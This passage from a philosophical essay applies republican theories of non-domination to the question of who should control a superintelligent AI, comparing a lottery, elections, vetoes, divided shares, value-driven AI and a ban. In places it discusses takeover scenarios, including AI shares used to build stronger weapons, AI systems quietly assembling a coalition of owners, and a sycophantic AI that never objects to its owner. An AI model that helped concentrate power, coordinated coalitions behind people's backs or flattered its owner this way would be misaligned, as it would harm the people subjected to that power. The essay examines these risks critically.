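| Whoever builds the AI first keeps it | The head of the project, with everyone else |
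| An elected sole controller | The winner of the election, with everyone else |
| Joint control, with a veto for each member | The members together, with everyone outside the group |
| Separate shares of control | Nobody alone while the shares stay equal, but perhaps a coalition |
| An AI that follows shared values and obeys nobody | No human being, but perhaps the AI |
| Nobody builds it | Nobody through the AI, though existing masters keep their power |

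The thought experiment assumes that control is indivisible, which rules out joint control and separate shares. That assumption may be false, so it also matters what people would gain by sharing control.

### Other routes to a sole controller

If the head of the laboratory keeps the AI, everyone else lives under one person's unchecked power, just as they would after the draw. They also never had the chance of winning that a draw would have given them, and control goes to someone who was determined enough to get there first. However, the head of the laboratory probably understands the system better than a random winner would, and nobody has to take it away from them.

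An election would let people consider the candidates' character and competence, which the draw ignores. But because so much power would be at stake, candidates would also have a strong incentive to lie about both. The winner would have the same power as someone chosen by lot. *What Role Can Equality Play in the Justification of Representative Democracy?* considers a system in which citizens elect one person every ten years to rule without checks, and concludes that the election would not make this compatible with social equality.

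The same paper argues that the best reason for elections is the practical one that they let people remove widely disliked leaders with little harm to society. Electing a sole controller wouldn't provide even that benefit, because nobody could make the controller hold the next election or leave after losing it.

### Vetoes

In Simpson's example, the president, the defence minister and the head of the general staff must turn their keys at exactly the same moment to launch a nuclear strike, so they have the power to launch only together. Joint control of the AI could work similarly, with fifty people who must all approve an order before the AI carries it out.

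Each of the fifty is fairly safe from the others because she can veto any order aimed at her, but Ben isn't a member, so he is less safe. If the fifty meet and make plans, they form a corporate body in Pettit's sense, which can dominate people just as Ana can. Ben is still better off than he would be under Ana alone, since one decent member can block an abuse. On Pettit's account, the members' vetoes reduce the domination by making the power harder to use. To end the domination, Ben and the other outsiders would need some control over the members.

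Giving everyone a veto would solve that problem, but the AI would then do almost nothing. Suppose a plan is so good that each person has only a one-in-a-billion chance of vetoing it. With eight billion people deciding independently, the chance that nobody vetoes it is about 0.03%.

Like the power to shut the AI down, a veto can be used as a threat. If the members must all agree every month to renew the AI's instructions, any one of them can demand a favour in return for agreeing.

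### When dividing beats drawing

A mixed constitution has "no one controlling authority" (Pettit 2009). People could perhaps divide the AI similarly, with each person running a separate system or using a fixed share of one system's capacity.

How much people gain by dividing something instead of holding a lottery for it depends on how quickly extra units lose their value. Suppose 100 people want a resource, and each values a share *s* of it at the square root of *s*. Four times as much is then worth only twice as much. With equal shares, each person gets 1/100 of the resource, which is worth

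√0.01 = 0.1.

A lottery for the whole resource gives each person a 1% chance of something worth √1 = 1, so its expected value is

0.01 × 1 = 0.01.

An equal share is worth ten times as much as a place in the lottery. The winner could narrow the gap by giving some of the resource away. If the winner kept half and divided the rest equally among the other 99, each person's expected value before the lottery would be about 0.077. To raise it to 0.1, the winner would have to give everyone an equal share, which everyone could have had without a lottery.

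Dividing the resource can be better than the lottery even if most of it is lost in the process. If 99% were lost, each person would get one ten-thousandth of the original amount, which is worth 0.01, the same as the lottery.

The result reverses when each extra unit is worth more than the last. If people value a share *s* at *s<sup>a</sup>*, an equal share is worth 100<sup>−*a*</sup>, while the lottery is always worth 1/100. Equal shares are better when *a* is less than 1, the two are equally good when *a* is 1, and the lottery is better when *a* is greater than 1. For example, if people value a share at its square, an equal share is worth 0.0001, compared with 0.01 for the lottery. The lottery is also better when a small share is useless, as with half a dose of medicine.

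For most people, control over an AI probably has diminishing value. The first small share would let Ben protect his home, his health and his income, and he may not care much about running strangers' lives as well. The example also leaves out any harm the winner might do to the losers, and including it would make the lottery look worse. But some uses of the AI might require full control. If a defence against engineered plagues works only when one system runs it everywhere, a hundredth of that defence may protect nobody.

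### Whether equal shares would stay equal

Two writers debated on an online forum in 2026 whether one person should control superintelligent AI or whether it should be spread widely. One was fairly optimistic about what a single person would do with an obedient superintelligence, and thought that spreading such powerful AI would be more dangerous. The other was sceptical about single rulers and preferred to spread it.

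The optimist argued that AI differs from a gun, which gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power. Someone with a share of a very capable AI could use it to build a better AI or invent new weapons, and eventually take over. To prevent this, somebody would have to watch everyone, and the watchers would have the concentrated power that dividing the AI was meant to avoid.

The sceptic replied that defences improve too. If someone makes a virus in a basement, someone else's AI can find a cure, and a police drone can shoot down an assassin's drone. The sceptic admitted that such defences might not work against every possible weapon, but thought the danger from a single ruler was much more certain.

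The optimist's worry is serious because defenders have to cope with every kind of weapon, while an attacker needs only one that works. But it applies to AI powerful enough to take over, and both writers saw value in ordinary people having weaker systems. Neither wanted to build a superintelligence that obeys people. They would have preferred to build none, or one that acts on good values.

### Leaving no human in charge

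If the AI followed shared values and obeyed nobody, Ana couldn't use it against Ben. Kolodny would say that Ben would then have no human superior, but Sparrow would say that the AI would still be his master.

Somebody would also have to decide what the shared values were. The designers could write in their own religion or favour their own country before the AI was switched on, and perhaps nobody could correct this afterwards. Letting the public amend the values later would give people a check on the AI, but someone who took control of the amendment process could become a sole controller.

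If nobody builds the AI, this source of domination doesn't arise, but people go without any cures or other benefits it might have brought.

Preventing anyone from building a superintelligence would also require some power over people. Inspectors might need to enter data centres and seize computer chips. But courts, voters and journalists could check the inspectors in familiar ways, because the inspectors wouldn't have a superintelligence. The main difficulty is keeping the ban in force, since one secret project could bring back the problem of who controls it.

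### Whether a people that can check its rulers is another master

Simpson argues that spreading power among many people always leaves someone with a master, contrary to what the comparison has assumed so far. To control the state, citizens must be able to act together against it, if necessary by revolution. But people who can overthrow a government can also overpower any one of their neighbours. So the people dominate Ben if they can check the state, and otherwise the state does.

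Simpson imagines a slave with three masters. No single master is strong enough to interfere with him, but any two together are. All three are kind and have no plan to join forces. The slave would still be wise to stay on good terms with them, and Pettit himself treats the need to ingratiate oneself with powerful people as a sign of unfreedom.

In another of Simpson's examples, a young Dalit man in rural India takes water from a well that higher castes also use. Within living memory, mobs killed people for this. Suppose the villagers now sincerely believe that everyone has equal dignity. If nothing but their convictions protects him, he is relying on their goodwill, which Pettit says is not enough for freedom.

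Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, give much the same reply that Pettit gives to Kolodny, and spell out what people need before they can act as a team. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours could successfully attack her together, but none could alone. Two who want to attack her can do so only if each knows that the other wants to and both know of a plan, such as where to meet. Finding a partner is also risky, because most neighbours would be appalled by the suggestion.

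Lovett and Pettit call a group *capable* if its members could act together as soon as they wanted to, because they would know one another's wishes and how to proceed. Other groups are merely potential teams.

Citizens can therefore be a team capable of controlling the government but not of attacking Ben. If the government cancels an election, protesters in a healthy democracy can expect support from other people and can use courts, newspapers and familiar forms of protest. Lovett and Pettit accept that citizens may lose their power over the government if the government frightens them or if they stop caring about politics.

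Kolodny objects that the people wouldn't need to attack Ben themselves, because they could stop restraining the state and let it attack him. Pettit answers that people can have a plan for checking the state without having one for ceasing to check it. Drivers who all follow the rules of the road, for example, have no plan for abandoning them together.

This answer is reasonable in a society where anyone might protest. In some societies, however, everybody has known that hardly anyone would object if the police beat members of a particular minority. By Lovett and Pettit's own test, a majority like that may well be a capable team, and republicans should say that it dominates the minority. But better laws and customs can correct this failure, so it doesn't show that freedom is impossible.

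The reply is less convincing in the case of the three masters. Lovett and Pettit say that if the masters cannot yet coordinate, they don't dominate the slave, though he may have reason to fear that they soon will. It seems strange that his freedom could depend on whether two of the masters have talked briefly.

Lovett and Pettit's argument relies on coordination being difficult, and advanced AI could make it much easier. Suppose 100 people each control an equal share of the AI's capacity. Their systems might privately identify 51 owners willing to exploit the other 49, assure each of the 51 that the others would join in, and supply a plan. Within an afternoon, a potential coalition could become able to act. Dividing control would therefore protect people only if something also prevented such coalitions.

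Simpson instead concludes from his argument that freedom requires civic virtue, because people always depend to some extent on other people's self-restraint. If he's right, a defender of the draw can say that every arrangement leaves Ben at somebody's mercy. But under the draw only Ana would have to turn against him, rather than many people at once as in a republic.

### If someone will rule in any case

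If people can't share the AI, build one that obeys nobody, or stop others from building it, every feasible option has one unchecked ruler, whether the builder, the winner of an election or the winner of the draw. The domination objection then can't help anyone choose between them.

Leaving the position of sole controller empty would be fairer than any lottery. If that is impossible, a draw with equal chances is the fairest way left to fill it.

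Equal chances would probably not be the deciding factor if one method were much safer than another. If careful screening could reduce the chance of a cruel ruler from 2% to 1%, most people would gladly give up an equal chance of ruling the world. Equal chances matter most when nobody can tell which candidate would rule better, or when people can't trust anyone to screen them.

Ben could therefore vote for the draw as the fairest way to pick a master and still object to having one.

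Defenders of the draw still have to show that nothing better is feasible. The laboratory has the AI at the beginning, so somebody must make it hand the AI over. A coalition of governments strong enough to do this, and to organise a lottery for eight billion people, might also be strong enough to set up a council or destroy the AI.

The defender can answer that transferring control to the winner might need only a few hours of cooperation, whereas a council would need it permanently. This is a good answer to the proposal for a council, but destroying the AI would also take only a few hours. To reject that option, the defender would have to add that somebody else would soon build another AI.

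### Non-domination as a constraint and as a goal

When domination is likely but not certain, what people should do depends on whether republicans treat non-domination as a constraint or a goal. As a constraint, it forbids putting anyone under a master, even to prevent someone else from dominating more people, while as a goal it requires people to minimize domination, even if this means creating some.

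Pettit treats non-domination as a goal, and in his 2009 summary of republicanism he calls it the primary ideal for governments to promote. Lovett and Pettit similarly want social structures that "maximize the expected nondomination" a person enjoys. They say republicans usually value non-domination because it contributes to well-being, whereas Kantian republicans such as Rainer Forst value it on grounds of moral duty. A view like Forst's fits more naturally with treating non-domination as a constraint than as a goal.

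Lovett and Pettit want to maximize expected non-domination, the chance that Ben has protection that would hold even if powerful people turned against him. This is different from the chance that a ruler will be kind.

A simplified case shows how the two views can disagree. A hundred people learn that a foreign rival has a 50% chance of completing an AI that would let him rule them all for 75 years. They can stop him by giving one of themselves, chosen by lot, unchecked command of a weaker system that will wear out after five years and cannot be replaced.

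If they hold the lottery, the winner will certainly dominate the other 99 people for five years, which comes to

99 × 5 = 495 person-years of domination.

If they refuse, the expected amount is

0.5 × 100 × 75 = 3,750 person-years.

Someone who wants to minimise domination would hold the lottery, but someone who treats non-domination as a constraint would refuse, because the hundred people would be creating a master themselves. If the rival had less than a 6.6% chance of succeeding, both would refuse.

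Now suppose the lottery winner would also rule for 75 years. Holding the lottery would then produce 99 × 75 = 7,425 person-years of domination, so even someone who wants to minimise domination would refuse to hold it unless the rival was more than 99% likely to succeed. With eight billion people, the rival's chance of success would have to be above 99.9999999875%.

In these figures, all domination counts as equally bad, but Pettit thinks it comes in degrees. If a year under the rival counted as twice as bad as a year under the lottery winner, the threshold in the group of a hundred would fall to 49.5%. Unless the rival's rule would be much worse than the winner's, though, even the goal of minimising domination supports a permanent draw only when somebody is almost certain to rule anyway.

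The constraint is awkward if the rival is certain to succeed, because refusing to hold the lottery then protects nobody, and the hundred people merely avoid choosing their own master. A supporter of the constraint could allow them to redirect a power that someone will have in any case, while still forbidding them to create one. This would permit the draw if the laboratory's head already had unchecked command of the AI and nobody could remove that command except by passing it to someone else, but it wouldn't permit building the AI in order to hold a draw for it.

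### If results alone decide

The philosopher Richard Arneson thinks neither equal chances nor equal power can justify a political system by itself. In *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), he argues that political power is power over other people's lives, and that nobody has a basic right to a share of it. He thinks societies should choose between democracy and autocracy according to which is likely to produce morally better results, including better protection of people's rights and greater happiness.

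On this *instrumentalist* view, people should put a random person in command of the AI only if this would produce better results than every feasible alternative. An instrumentalist can explain why the idea is so alarming by pointing out that unchecked rulers have often done terrible things. But if someone had strong evidence that Ana would rule better than any democracy, Arneson's theory would support her rule, and Ben's complaint about having no say would not in itself count against it.

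Instrumentalists therefore need to know what an ordinary person would do with an obedient superintelligence. The two writers who disagreed about dividing the AI also disagreed about this.

The optimist thinks most people feel more goodwill than ill will toward others. Past rulers often behaved badly because they feared that rivals might kill them and their families. A ruler whom nobody could threaten would have less reason to be cruel, and might gradually become a better person. The optimist guesses, based on reading about psychopathy and related research, that fewer than 1% of people are sadistic toward most others. The optimist is also unsure whether the hopeful view is right at all.

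The sceptic thinks how rulers treat people depends mainly on how little power those people have compared with them. King Leopold II of Belgium was good to the Belgians while his subjects in the Congo suffered horribly. A ruler who no longer needed anyone's work might have no use for most people. Even a well-meaning ruler could force a religion or an ideology on everybody, and an AI designed to please its owner might never object.

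A commenter on the debate suggested imagining a three-year-old who gets whatever they ask the AI for and faces difficulties only when they request them. It isn't obvious that the child would grow up wise or kind, and an adult with unlimited power might not do much better.

None of this amounts to strong evidence, since historical rulers always had something to fear and psychologists have studied people with far less power.

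However, the optimist's guesses, if roughly right, support an instrumental argument for the draw. The optimist estimates a 1% to 10% risk of a truly horrible outcome if one of the people most likely to gain control of the AI does so, partly because malevolent people are overrepresented in powerful positions. If fewer than 1% of the general population are sadistic, a random winner could be safer than whoever won the race to build the AI.

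But the same guess favours drawing several people over drawing one. Suppose exactly 1% of people are sadistic. A single controller chosen by lot would have a 1% chance of being sadistic. If the organisers drew three people and the AI required two of them to agree, the chance that at least two were sadistic would be

3 × 0.01<sup>2</sup> × 0.99 + 0.01<sup>3</sup> = 0.000298,

or about 0.03%. The optimist also thinks a small cooperative group would probably be safer than one person. An instrumentalist who trusts these guesses should therefore choose the single winner over the group only if joint control is impossible or has some serious cost. Three people could still share the same dangerous beliefs, and one of them might find a way to get rid of the other two.
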